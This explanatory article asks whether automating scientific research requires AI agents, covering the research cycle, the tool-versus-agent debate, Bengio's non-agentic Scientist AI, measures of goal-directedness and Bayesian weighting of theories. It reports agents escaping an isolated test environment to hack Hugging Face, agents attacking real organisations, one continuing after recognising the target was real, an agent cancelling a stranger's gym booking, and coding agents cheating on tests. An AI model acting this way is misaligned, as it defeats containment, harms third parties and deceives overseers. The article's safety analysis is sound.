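# Does automating scientific research require AI agents?

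## The research cycle, and two meanings of "AI scientist"

Research automation is the use of computer systems to do scientific work that people would otherwise do, such as proposing explanations, designing experiments, running them and drawing conclusions from the results. An early example is DENDRAL, a program that Stanford researchers developed in the 1960s and 1970s to infer the structure of molecules from mass-spectrometry data. Adam, a robot that the computer scientist Ross King and his co-workers described in 2004 and 2009, automated much more of this work. It stored rival hypotheses about yeast genes, chose experiments to distinguish between them, ran those experiments with laboratory robotics and then updated the probability of each hypothesis.

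Most newer systems of this kind are agents. An agent chooses actions to bring about some outcomes rather than others, and systems can be agents to different degrees. Given a research goal, these systems choose their own steps until they judge the work done. Whether science needs agents is disputed. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that a system which only explains and predicts could do the intellectual part of research, while people do the acting. They favor this approach because they fear that very capable agents with badly specified goals could escape human control. Critics reply that a system without agency would be slower and less capable, or would turn into an agent anyway.

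### One turn of the cycle

Scientific work follows a loop called the research cycle: form hypotheses, choose an experiment, run it, interpret the result, revise the hypotheses, and repeat. A case from cancer research shows that only a small part of this loop involves acting on the world.

OTS167 is an experimental drug that stops cancer cells from dividing. In 2017 it was in several clinical trials, on the understanding that it works by blocking MELK, an enzyme that several types of tumour seemed to need. Another possible explanation is that the drug acts on something else in the cell and MELK plays no part. Stating these two explanations and working out what each implies are both inference. If tumours depend on MELK, cells that lack it should grow badly, and a drug that acts only through MELK should not affect any that survive. If MELK plays no part, cells without it should grow as usual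 and the drug should still stop them from dividing.

Then somebody has to choose an experiment. Scientists would learn almost nothing from treating more tumour cells with OTS167, because both explanations predict that the cells stop dividing. Earlier studies had used RNA interference, which lowers the amount of a protein in the cell. Disabling the gene with CRISPR/Cas9, a gene-editing tool, is more precise. Choosing an experiment involves two separate steps. The first is to rank the candidates by how much scientists would learn from each, which is a calculation and therefore inference again. The second is to commit a laboratory's money and several weeks of its time to the top-ranked experiment, and only this step is a choice in the full sense.

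Running the experiment is an action. In *CRISPR/Cas9 mutagenesis invalidates a putative cancer dependency targeted in on-going clinical trials* (2017), Lin, Giuliano and colleagues disabled MELK in breast cancer cells and cells from six other cancer types. The edited cells doubled at the normal rate, and the drug still worked on them.

Interpreting this result is again inference, and it can be done with arithmetic. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a laboratory had given the MELK explanation an 80% probability, and thought that drug-sensitive cells without MELK had a 5% chance of turning up if that explanation were right and a 90% chance if it were wrong. Multiplying gives 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 for the first case and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for the second, so once such cells are found, the probability of the MELK explanation falls to 0.04 / 0.22, or about 18%. This revised probability is called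 the posterior, and the calculation does not depend on which answer the laboratory would have liked.

The revised picture raises a new question, because the drug's actual mechanism is still unknown. Li, in *Breakthroughs in Medicinal Chemistry*, reports the next turn of the cycle for another cancer drug, OTS964. Earlier work had named PBK as its target, but researchers traced its effect to the protein CDK11. The cycle can go on for a very long time. Doctors widely prescribe metformin for type 2 diabetes, yet Agius, Ford and Chachra (2020), in *The Metformin Mechanism on Gluconeogenesis and AMPK Activation*, still found several incompatible accounts of how it lowers glucose production in the liver.

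The MELK case makes research look more like pure inference than it often is, because the question was sharp and one experiment nearly settled it. Research requires choices at every step when nobody yet knows what to ask, or when experiments fail halfway and someone must decide whether to repair or abandon them.

### Models, scaffolds and agents

Most current systems are built on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to assign probabilities to possible continuations of a given text. Repeatedly sampling from these probabilities produces sentences, computer code or a plan for an experiment. Bengio and his co-authors do not consider a model with only this training goal-directed, because it reproduces the distribution of human text and has no preference for one state of the world over another.

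Developers usually add a further stage, reinforcement learning. The model produces many outputs, each receives a score (the reward), and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The score may come from human raters or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. According to Bengio and colleagues, this stage is one source of goal-directedness.

A language model on its own only returns text. Program code must call the model and act on its output, for example by running the code it wrote, fetching a paper, or sending instructions to a robot. This surrounding code is called the scaffold, and there are two ways to build one for research. In a fixed pipeline, people set the order of the steps in advance. For example, one model call proposes hypotheses, another drafts a test, a script runs the test, and a final call writes up the result. In an autonomous agent, the model's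 output determines which step comes next and when to stop, and the scaffold carries out each step.

The same model can be used in a pipeline or an agent. Given the OTS167 problem, a pipeline might disable MELK, report that the drug still works, and stop. An agent might go on to look for the real target, even though nobody had written that step. Many products fall between the two, and *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) treats research assistants and research agents as points on a continuum of autonomy.

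### Two uses of one name

In common usage, an "AI scientist" is an agent. Jedlička lists the phrase among the popular names for systems in which several agents divide up literature search, hypothesis generation and criticism. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, defines it more strictly as an agent that proposes hypotheses, designs experiments, has them carried out, interprets the results and revises its hypotheses. Under his definition, a language model that writes a research paper does not automatically qualify, and neither does a predictive model, however valuable its predictions are to science.

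Bengio and his co-authors use a similar term, "Scientist AI", for nearly the opposite thing. Their Scientist AI is a proposed non-agentic design, modelled on an idealised scientist who wants only to understand. Given a question, it returns the probability that an answer is true. In the research cycle, it would maintain probabilities over competing theories and suggest informative experiments for humans to perform or simulate. Such a system might have estimated the probability that the MELK explanation was true and proposed the gene-editing test, but somebody would still have had to edit the cells. King would presumably call the system an assistant.

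A survey of the field grades systems by autonomy. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *From AI for Science to Agentic Science*, set out these levels:

| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Computational oracle | Returns an output for a given input on one well-defined task | Form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret results |
| 2. Automated research assistant | Carries out a sequence of actions to reach a set sub-goal, such as a standard data analysis | Supply the hypothesis and the direction, and take back control afterwards |
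| 3. Autonomous scientific partner | Runs the whole cycle, including forming its own hypotheses | Set broad directions and check the discoveries |

Wei and colleagues add a fourth level, the "generative architect", which would invent new instruments, methods and conceptual frameworks. The label for Level 3 somewhat overstates what present systems can do. They place Google's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin at that level, but Jedlička notes that human experts still oversee both.

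For Level 3 the survey gives a formal objective:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, I(H_t;\, s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here π is a policy, a rule for picking an action a in a state s, where the state includes everything the system has learned so far. H is the current set of hypotheses, and I measures how much the next state will reveal about them. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives less weight to what the system learns later. Under this objective, the system acts to learn as much as possible over an unlimited future.

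Bengio and his co-authors also rank experiments by how much each would reveal about the competing theories. In the survey's formula, a system selects a whole course of action to maximise the same quantity, whereas Scientist AI would score proposed experiments and hand them to people.

This also makes Scientist AI hard to place on the survey's scale. It would generate theories and propose experiments, which is Level 3 work, but like a Level 1 oracle, it would take no actions of its own. The scale is built on the assumption that a system doing more of the thinking also does more of the acting. The dispute is largely about whether the two have to increase together.

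### Tool and agent

The disagreement predates the systems it now concerns. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, reviewed a charity that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. One of his complaints was that the Institute took it for granted that a very intelligent machine would be an agent.

His counterexample was Google Maps. The program scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it, and the program has no reason to trick anyone. Karnofsky distinguished tools from agents by their instructions. Both first calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given the available data. A tool then displays the result, along with the likely consequences and the alternatives, while an agent executes the action.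 If the same route calculation controlled a steering wheel, the tool would become an agent, even though the calculation was unchanged. In his *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Institute, preferred to call such tools "non-self-modifying planning Oracles", a name that makes the planning explicit.

Research makes it harder to separate tools from agents, because it needs new data and collecting data is an action. Karnofsky's answer was that a tool would take its existing data as fixed and, if more would help, display what to collect and why. People could later stop reviewing particular steps once experience had shown that they worked as intended. His plan is close to the division of labour that Bengio and his co-authors proposed thirteen years later. It is also a concession, because each review that people drop makes the arrangement somewhat more like an agent.

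The weaker part of his case is the assumption that programmers can separate the calculation from the execution. He based it on the software of 2012 and said he was not highly confident it would hold for intelligence in general. Programmers don't write these two steps into a trained neural network. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a chess-playing network that proposes a move immediately, with no explicit search. Its planning is implicit in what it has learned. A user can still refuse to play the move, but switching off the planning would be harder.

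### Three questions in one dispute

People who argue about agents in science often slide between three claims and cite evidence for one in support of another.

Whether research can be done without agents is a separate question from how fast it would go. Bengio and colleagues think research can be done without them, even when it involves experiments, though they say only that agentic AI "may not be needed". They point to AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. AlphaFold is good evidence that one difficult piece of inference needs no agent, but much weaker evidence about the whole research cycle. As King observes of predictive models in general, people choose the problem, the training data and the measure of success.

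The best-known argument that automating science without agents would be less efficient is Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Branwen argues that agents will be better at both acting and learning, because they can choose which data to learn from and how to use their computing time. Part of the argument is almost true by definition, since an agent can always restrict itself to answering questions. The best agent should therefore do at least as well as the best tool, provided, as Branwen acknowledges, that it has enough data to learn when acting does not help. Someone could accept all of this and still prefer slower science with less risk, though competition makes that preference harder to maintain. Karnofsky had already replied to the objection that people would build agents to outrace their rivals, saying that the remedy for such people was security measures.

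A system without agency could become agentic in two ways. First, a user could repeatedly ask a Scientist AI what an agent would do to reach some goal, have a scaffold execute each answer, and feed the new observations into the next query. Bengio and colleagues describe this route themselves and want safeguards and laws against it. Second, training could produce goal-directed behaviour that no designer had specified, called implicit agency. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) offer a formal argument that the right kind of training makes a dangerous outcome of this sort improbable. They state that the argument covers only what arises within the predictor, and that someone could still build the predictor into an agent.

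## The components of agency, and whether they come apart

If agency is a single property, a system that is better at research would probably have more of it. Developers might be able to build a system with only some components of agency if those components are separate properties. Bengio and his co-authors are relying on this second view. Several groups have published lists of the components, and they disagree most about goals.

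### The three pillars

Bengio and colleagues describe three "pillars" of agency, each a matter of degree, and credit the idea to frameworks by the computer scientist David Krueger and the physicist Max Tegmark. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but completely paralysed, may be highly intelligent but has none. Intelligence is the ability to gain knowledge and reason with it. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer some states of the environment to others.

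They define a goal-directed system as one that breaks a symmetry between outcomes. Before anyone specifies a goal, winning and losing are two ways for a chess game to end, and no fact about the world determines which a program should favour. A chess program favours one of them, and its programmers could have made it favour the other by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

Compare a classifier, a program that assigns probabilities to categories. Suppose that 30% of some type of compound is toxic and that the classifier has no way to tell the toxic ones apart. In standard training, the penalty for each compound is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct category. If it always gives "toxic" a probability of q, its average penalty is

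$$-0.3\log q - 0.7\log(1-q)$$

which is lowest when q is 0.3. The data alone fix the answer, so Bengio and his co-authors do not count this classifier as goal-directed. If the developers now double the penalty on toxic compounds, the minimum moves to 0.6 / 1.3, or about 46%. The extra 16 points come from a decision that overlooking a toxic compound is worse than raising a false alarm. Bengio and his co-authors say that a classifier with this kind of weighting does have a preference.

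The test is clear but broad. Even the lopsided classifier passes it, though most people would hesitate to say it pursues a goal, since it overstates toxicity but doesn't affect how toxic compounds are. It belongs at the bottom of the scale. A chess program is much higher because it selects each move for its effect on how the game ends.

Bengio and colleagues add that a goal-directed system needs some persistent state, since it has to keep track of which outcome it favours. Their Scientist AI is meant to be intelligent but not goal-directed, and to have very few affordances. They think removing one of these three components would be enough, but they constrain two for redundancy.

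### Other lists

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, decline to define agency and instead list four characteristics that tend to increase it:

- underspecification, the degree to which a system can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it
- directness of impact, the degree to which its actions affect the world with no human in between
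- goal-directedness, the degree to which it acts as if its designers had built or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective
- long-term planning, the degree to which its decisions depend on one another over time, or its predictions reach far ahead

Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, the user types the queries, picks the papers, reads them and writes the text. A more agentic system receives only the topic and does the rest, and the user can no longer specify which papers are relevant. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) uses the same four characteristics to explain that agents pose new risks because they can cause harm directly, whereas a chatbot often causes harm through a person who acts on its output.

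This list does not include intelligence or use the word "autonomy". Chan and his co-authors treat autonomy mainly as directness of impact, and they regard many factory robots as highly autonomous but without agency, because the robots affect only the product they are making. This distinction is useful for laboratories, where a robot can pipette all night without supervision and without choosing anything.

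The two definitions of goal-directedness also differ over whether an ordinary classifier's accuracy counts as a goal. The classifier acts exactly as if someone had trained it to minimise a quantifiable penalty, so it is highly goal-directed on a literal reading of Chan's definition, but not at all on Bengio's. A critic who says that "every trained system has an objective" is using something close to Chan's definition. Bengio and his co-authors can accept that statement in this sense, because their claim is about preferences over what happens in the world.

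In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) grade AI agents from 0 to 5 on four dimensions. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction. Efficacy combines how much a system can change its environment with how much that environment matters, so slight control over physical things gets the same grade as moderate control exercised through people. Goal complexity is the difficulty of the goals a system can handle, and generality is the range of tasks it can do.

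Their ratings show that "goal complexity" differs from goal-directedness. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, gets a 2 because it pursues a single aim through a long sequence of moves. ChatGPT-3.5 gets a 3 because it can respond sensibly to complicated requests. Bengio's definition would probably reverse the order, since AlphaGo clearly favours winning, while a chatbot mostly takes its aims from its user. Goal complexity measures what a system could do with a goal if it had one, so it is closer to intelligence than to goal-directedness.

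Efficacy raises a harder problem for Scientist AI. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give a zero for efficacy only to systems that only observe. ChatGPT-3.5 gets a 2, above AlphaGo's 1, even though it can only produce text, because people read the text and act on it. A system that shows scientists which theories are probably true would influence people in the same way. When Bengio and his co-authors say that Scientist AI has few affordances, they partly mean that it has no freedom over its answer, since each question has only one correct probability. But that answer could still have a very large effect, for example if a health ministry relied on it.

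### Putting a number on goal-directedness

These definitions are all verbal, which leaves room for argument about whether a particular system meets them. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) offers a formula instead. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that attributing goals to something is justified when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Under the formula, a system is goal-directed towards an outcome to the extent that assuming it is trying to bring about that outcome predicts its behaviour better than chance. MacDermott later became a co-author of the Scientist AI proposal.

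Their example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at the left or right end. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. To score it, an investigator proposes a goal and gives it values, say +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The investigator then imagines a whole family of mice that pursue this goal with different levels of skill and are otherwise as random as possible. A number β sets the skill: at zero the mouse moves at random, and as β grows it approaches perfection. The score is how well the best-fitting member of this family predicts the real mouse, minus how well pure chance predicts it. For a single decision d with n options in a situation s, it is

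$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\log \pi_\beta(d \mid s)\big] - \log\frac{1}{n}, \qquad \pi_\beta(d \mid s) \propto e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d,\, s]}$$

where π is the real mouse's behaviour, U is the value of the outcome, and MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. The best fit here is β = log 2, which gives an imaginary mouse that also finds the cheese 80% of the time. Its average log-probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or −0.50. A coin flip gets log ½, or −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's score, and a mouse that always found the cheese would get 0.69.

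Reassuringly, doubling the value of the cheese doesn't change the score, and random behaviour scores zero, as does any system that cannot affect the outcome in question. Two other properties are less intuitive. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident, and larger problems allow higher scores, because they give more opportunity for evidence to build up.

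Researchers can also compute the score without knowing the goal, by searching many candidate goals for the one that best predicts the system's behavior. This helps when, for example, someone suspects a recommendation system of influencing its users but cannot say in which direction. MacDermott and his co-authors tried both versions in a small simulated grid with a cliff along one edge. As they made the agent's moves more random, both scores fell. When they made the task easier by enlarging the target from one square to four, the score for the known goal fell, because success had become weaker evidence of trying. The score for an unknown goal stayed higher, because the agent always went to the nearest target squares and so looked as if it were aiming for those in particular.

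Nobody has yet used this measure to settle an argument about an AI scientist, and doing so would be hard. The investigator has to run the system in its environment, because records of past behaviour are not enough, and the calculation may be impractical for large problems. The choice of outcome matters even more. Any system that always responds in the same way counts as maximally goal-directed towards its own outputs, so scoring a language model on the text it produces would reveal very little. The investigator has to guess what the model might be using the text to influence in the world, and a wrong guess can give a misleadingly low score.

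An honest predictor could also get a high score by accident. Suppose a hospital always follows a predictor's advice about which drug will work, and the patients recover. The hypothesis that the predictor picks its answers so that patients recover would fit those answers very well, even if the predictor only reports probabilities. To distinguish this hypothesis from honest prediction, an investigator would need cases in which the accurate answer leads to a worse outcome. MacDermott and colleagues suggest something similar for future work, which is to change a system's circumstances and see which apparent goals persist. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, because of technical and conceptual problems with formalising goals. That would be a problem for a regulator who wanted a legal threshold.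 It matters less for comparing two systems on an outcome the investigator has fixed beforehand, and MacDermott and colleagues already describe their score as evidence relative to the chosen variables.

### Five research systems compared

For research, three more features are worth separating from the pillars.

One component of agency is choosing the next step. A fixed pipeline can run unattended for a week without the model ever making that choice, so a long unsupervised run is weak evidence of agency.

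Another component is whether memory persists between calls. A model without persistent memory cannot continue a plan from one call to the next unless the scaffold saves its notes and passes them back. The lack of memory limits plans more than preferences, because any preference that training has built into the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) is present on every call.

The last component is whether training rewarded real outcomes, meaning what happened after the model's outputs were used. A structure predictor learns by comparing its output with structures that laboratories have already measured, which its output can't change. By contrast, training a coding agent on whether its program worked reinforces whatever produced that result, including cheating on the tests. This distinction doesn't always separate predictors from agents, since Chan et al. point out that even a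 simple predictive algorithm can, under some training procedures, end up shifting its users' interests instead of predicting them better.

The table assesses five kinds of system against these features and the pillars. A Bayesian optimiser fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to propose the experiment most likely to improve some quantity, such as the yield of a reaction. In an evolutionary search, a language model writes variations on a program, other code scores them, and the model uses the best ones to write the next round. The Predictor is the question-answering component of Scientist AI. The entries for the first four kinds are judgements about typical versions, and individual products vary.

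| | Protein-structure predictor | Bayesian optimiser | Language model in an evolutionary search | Coding agent with a research question | Scientist AI Predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affordances | Returns a structure | Proposes an experiment, or runs it if connected to equipment | Writes programs that other code runs | Runs code, edits files, often uses the internet | Returns a probability |
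| Goal-directedness | Little or none | Explicit: improve a quantity people chose | Explicit in the selection rule; the model may add more | From its instructions and its training | None, by design |
| Intelligence | Narrow | Narrow | Broad model, narrow task | Broad | Broad, by design |
| Who chooses the next step | The user | A formula, within limits people set | Fixed code | The model | The user or the scaffold |
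| Memory between calls | None | All results so far | The scaffold keeps the best programs | Files, notes and past messages | None, by design |
| Did training reward real outcomes? | No | No; it learns from results but earns no reward | Often, before the search began | Usually | No, by design |

A system can have some of these features without the others. The Bayesian optimiser has an explicit goal, stores every result, chooses its own experiments and may even control a robot. Yet it poses almost no threat, because it models only a handful of temperatures and concentrations. The structure predictor is far better than any person at its one task and doesn't need a goal to do it.

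The combination that matters most to this dispute is broad intelligence without goals, and the table's only example of it is a design. The closest existing system is a language model that hasn't yet been trained with reinforcement learning. It has broad knowledge and, on Bengio's definition, no goals. Such models show that the combination is possible at a moderate level of ability, but they are weaker evidence that it is possible in systems that could outperform the best human scientists.

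### Is removing one pillar enough?

Bengio and colleagues claim that an AI system needs all three pillars to pose the dangers they describe, and that eliminating any one would therefore address most categories of loss-of-control risk. Krueger appears to make a stronger claim. According to *Scientist AI*, notes on a talk about the proposal, he named intelligence, affordances and "self" (internal goals), and held that any two of these together are safe.

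"Most categories" is easier to defend than "safe", because a malicious user can supply the goal and the ability to act, and needs only the intelligence from the machine. Bengio and his co-authors accept this and treat misuse as a separate problem to be handled by security measures and law.

The Bayesian optimiser is good evidence for the claim about loss of control, since it lacks only broad intelligence and nobody worries about it. But the argument also assumes that a system with two of the pillars cannot acquire the third. How safe that assumption is depends on which pillar developers remove.

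Limited affordances look the least secure. Bengio and his colleagues note that even a system on an isolated computer can influence the people who operate it, and that a system with no affordances would be useless. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, review a 2026 case in which OpenAI's agents were supposed to work separately in an isolated test environment. The agents used a service meant only for installing software to leave messages for one another, and later to reach the public internet, where they broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Because they had intelligence and a goal, the agents were able to gain affordances that nobody meant to provide, along with a crude form of shared memory.

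In some incidents at Anthropic, a configuration error connected test machines to the internet, and agents attacked real organisations that they thought were part of the exercise. One older model continued after recognising that its target was probably real, while a newer model in another incident stopped. The circumstances differed, so this is not a controlled comparison. Still, once the limit on affordances had failed, the outcome depended on what the model was inclined to do.

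Narrow intelligence is a harder limit for a system to overcome by itself. A driving system, for example, has no obvious route from steering to general knowledge. Bengio and his co-authors think that narrow agents could operate safely if their limits make the risk small enough. They mention a robotic apparatus for drug discovery as a possible use, but warn that several narrow systems might collude. Narrowness also removes much of the benefit for research. A narrow agent could have run the MELK experiments, but it would not have raised the initial doubt about the drug's mechanism.

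Scientist AI depends most on removing the remaining pillar, goal-directedness. A scaffold can restore it by prompting the model for ways to reach a goal and carrying out its answers. Whether goals could also arise in training without anyone adding them is a separate question.

Some critics doubt that developers can remove goals from AI systems. In *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, Gillen writes that he used to believe a language model with a little fine-tuning would stay close to a harmless simulator. He now thinks he was wrong, because he had not considered what useful superhuman capability would require. He argues that any system with such capability is goal-directed in at least one sense, because it needs an internal account of how its actions would produce particular results.

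An epidemiological model can represent exactly how vaccination reduces infections without preferring fewer infections, so Gillen's point, as stated, shows less than it seems to. In Bengio's terms, knowing which actions lead to which outcomes is part of intelligence, and a system is goal-directed only when it selects its outputs to bring about an outcome. The 2026 paper on the Predictor by Bengio and colleagues relies on this distinction between forecasting what an agent would do and being an agent. Still, Gillen's point suggests that the remaining gap is small, because a system that already knows how to bring about any outcome needs only a rule for picking one. Adding that rule becomes more dangerous as the system gets better at prediction.

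### Where the agency is located

Research as a whole always involves some agency, because someone or something has to commit money and time to one experiment rather than another. Until now, people have mostly done this. If machines take over the whole research cycle, some part of the system must make these commitments, and the remaining dispute is about which part.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profiles describe a model in a particular setting. Developers can raise a language model's efficacy by giving it tools, and help it handle longer goals by giving it memory, without changing the underlying model. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel ask when one agent becomes a different agent but don't settle the question. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* proposes treating goal-directedness as emerging from several interacting agents rather than from a single model.

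Bengio and his colleagues accept that a complete system may need agency, and argue about where developers should put it. Agency can be implicit in learned weights or explicit in the scaffold's code. A Bayesian optimiser, for example, contains a line of code that chooses the experiment with the highest expected improvement. An auditor can read, change or delete that line, and can be fairly sure that the rest of the program contains no second aim. A coding agent's weights contain no comparable line, so the auditor has to infer its aims from its behaviour, and may not have tested the situation that reveals them.

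Lu and Bengio describe how the explicit version would handle a software repair. The scaffold receives the goal and proposes installing a patch. The Predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the fault, interrupt an essential service or open a new weakness. Separate code compares these estimates with limits that people have set, then permits the action, asks for human approval or falls back on a safer option. The assembled system therefore chooses actions even though the Predictor does not, and an outside observer would reasonably call it an agent.

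Lu and Bengio also observe that the boundary of "the system" is relative. A model can be a component of an agent, and that agent can be a component of something larger, so the whole may be an agent even if its innermost part is not. Responsibility can also be spread across these layers, as one of their cases shows. A man in Australia asked his AI agent if it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking service did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and removed the person at the front of the queue. Lu and Bengio assign part of the failure to the model, which pursued the request in a way its user had not asked for, and part to the booking service, which should have rejected the cancellation.

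Putting agency in code helps an auditor only if the code contains the rule for choosing what to do. A scaffold can be ten readable lines that prompt the model for the next action, carry it out, report the result and repeat. An auditor would learn almost nothing from those lines about what the system will do, because every real choice happens inside the model. The optimiser's rule for choosing, by contrast, is written in its code.

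Much therefore depends on how the scaffold in the Scientist AI arrangement comes up with its plans. Ordinary code can rank a list of reactions by expected yield, but it is much less clear that it could examine the OTS167 results and decide to search for the drug's real target. If developers use a language model trained by reinforcement learning for that job, the planner reintroduces implicit agency, and safety depends on the Predictor catching bad proposals. Bengio and his co-authors say that such a guardrail must be at least as capable as the system it checks.

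## Explaining data without pursuing a goal

The more research a pure predictor can do, the less is left for a planner that might have goals of its own. In one narrow field, prediction has already replaced laboratory work that used to take months or years. DeepMind's neural network AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein. A protein is a folded chain of amino acids, and its shape largely determines what it does in the cell. Biologists can cheaply read the order of the amino acids from a gene, but measuring the shape requires X-ray crystallography or a similarly laborious method.

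### AlphaFold and the people around it

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes the version that made AlphaFold famous. It takes a protein's amino-acid sequence, the sequences of related proteins and, where available, the known structures of similar ones. The related sequences contain indirect evidence about shape, because if two distant positions on the chain tend to mutate together over evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein. AlphaFold then predicts the position of every atom except the hydrogens and gives each amino acid a score from 0 to 100 that estimates how accurate the prediction is there.

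AlphaFold was tested at CASP, a blind contest held every two years. Laboratories provide proteins whose structures they have measured, or soon will, but have not published. The organisers send out the sequences, and each team submits its predicted structures. At CASP14, in 2020, AlphaFold's median error in placing the backbone of the chain was 0.96 ångströms, leaving out the worst-fitting 5% of each protein. The next best method's error was 2.8 ångströms. For comparison, a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms across. Since the teams couldn't look up the answers, this was strong evidence that the network had learned something general about how proteins fold.

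People did nearly everything else. Crystallographers had spent decades measuring the structures that AlphaFold learned from, DeepMind's researchers chose the problem and designed the network, and other laboratories measured the shapes used to check its predictions. Biologists still have to decide which proteins to study and what to do with the predictions. AlphaFold could have predicted the shape of MELK, for example, but not whether tumours need it. It also doesn't provide a readable theory of folding, because what it has learned is spread over millions of weights.

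### A predictor for any statement

Scientist AI, a 2025 design by Bengio and colleagues, is meant to estimate how likely any statement is to be true, much as AlphaFold predicts protein shapes, and also to give its reasons. A world model generates theories that would explain the available data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system would summarise the reasons for each answer, and a person or another AI could ask it to justify any step in more detail, much as scientists do when they review each other's papers.

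Scientist AI's theories would also cover people. It would learn to explain why people wrote what they did, whereas a language model learns to imitate their writing.

The 2025 proposal contains no equations, but Bengio and colleagues supply the mathematics in their 2026 paper. In that paper, a theory is a causal model, meaning a program that lists which facts about the world directly influence which others and by what rule, with some room for chance. Causal models matter for research because experiments are interventions. Cells that happen to contain little MELK may differ from other cells in many ways, so if they grow slowly, it doesn't follow that disabling MELK slows growth. Unlike a list of correlations, a causal model can distinguish cells that happen to contain little MELK from cells in which it has been disabled.

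The paper also assumes that every future event obeys a mechanism that already operates in past data. In other words, the laws of nature don't change. Without this assumption, no amount of past data would support a prediction about a new experiment.

### Weighing theories against data

Before seeing any data, the system needs a prior probability for each theory. Bengio and colleagues want a broad prior that doesn't favour any outcome, and they suggest one that shrinks exponentially as theories get longer. In the simplest version, the prior halves with each extra bit. The number of possible programs doubles with each extra bit, so if the prior shrank more slowly, nearly all of its weight would fall on very long theories.

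Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the data. If ℓ(T) is the length of theory T in bits and D is the data, the posterior is

$$P(T \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid T)\, 2^{-\ell(T)}}{\sum_{T'} P(D \mid T')\, 2^{-\ell(T')}}$$

The numerator is large for a theory that is short and makes the data likely. The denominator adds up the same quantity for all theories, so that the probabilities sum to 1. To predict an outcome y of an experiment x, the system averages the predictions of all the theories, weighted by their posterior probabilities:

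$$P(y \mid x, D) = \sum_{T} P(T \mid D)\, P(y \mid x, T)$$

Suppose there are only two theories about an experimental drug. Theory A holds that the drug harms every kind of cell. Theory B adds an exception, that the liver breaks the drug down before it does any damage. The exception makes B 3 bits longer, so the prior odds are 2³ to 1, or 8 to 1, in favour of A. Early results at a low dose are 32 times more likely under B than under A. The posterior odds of A to B are therefore 8 to 32, or 1 to 4, which gives A a probability of 0.2 and B 0.8.

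Doctors now want to know whether a higher dose will damage the liver. The probability of damage is 0.9 under A and 0.1 under B, so the predicted probability is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26.

A scientist who adopted only the better theory would have answered 0.1. A hospital that cancels any trial with more than a 20% risk of liver damage would go ahead with this one based on that answer, but would cancel it based on the average of 0.26. This is why Bengio and his co-authors want a system that considers several theories at once. The system would also update each theory's weight on new evidence. If the trial went ahead and the damage occurred, A's probability would rise from 0.2 to 0.18 / 0.26, or about 0.69.

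The prior has a considerable effect in this example. With equal priors, B's posterior would have been 32/33 and the prediction about 0.12, which is within the hospital's limit. But a theory's length in bits depends on the language it is written in, and another language could easily shrink or reverse a 3-bit difference. The choice of language matters less as data accumulate, because it shifts the odds by a fixed amount while the evidence keeps growing. It matters most in young fields with few experiments, where scientists would most like help.

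A larger problem is that nobody can compute these sums. One hundred bits can store only about a dozen letters, but there are about 10³⁰ different programs of that length. Bengio and colleagues therefore want to train a neural network to output the averaged prediction directly. Their training objective would reach its minimum only when the network's outputs equal the posterior probabilities, so more computing power should bring the outputs closer to those probabilities.

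### Facts and records of who said what

Bayes' rule takes the data as true, which causes trouble when most of the data are text, because people write to persuade and entertain as well as to inform. According to *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, a model trained on this text learns people's mistakes and how they use language to get what they want. The paper's remedy starts from the fact that a particular source wrote each sentence at a particular time, which is true even when the sentence is false. For example, it is true that Ptolemy wrote that the Sun goes around the Earth.

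Contextualization rewrites the training data on this principle. It treats direct measurements, proven statements and the outputs of executed programs as facts. Everything else becomes a communication act, a record of what a named source said, where and when. For example, "Hello!" is neither true nor false, but "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'" is either true or false. The Predictor learns only from the rewritten records.

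Suppose an article says that breast cancers need MELK. The rewritten record would say that certain researchers made this claim in a certain journal and year. The Predictor would still treat it as an open question whether breast cancers need MELK.

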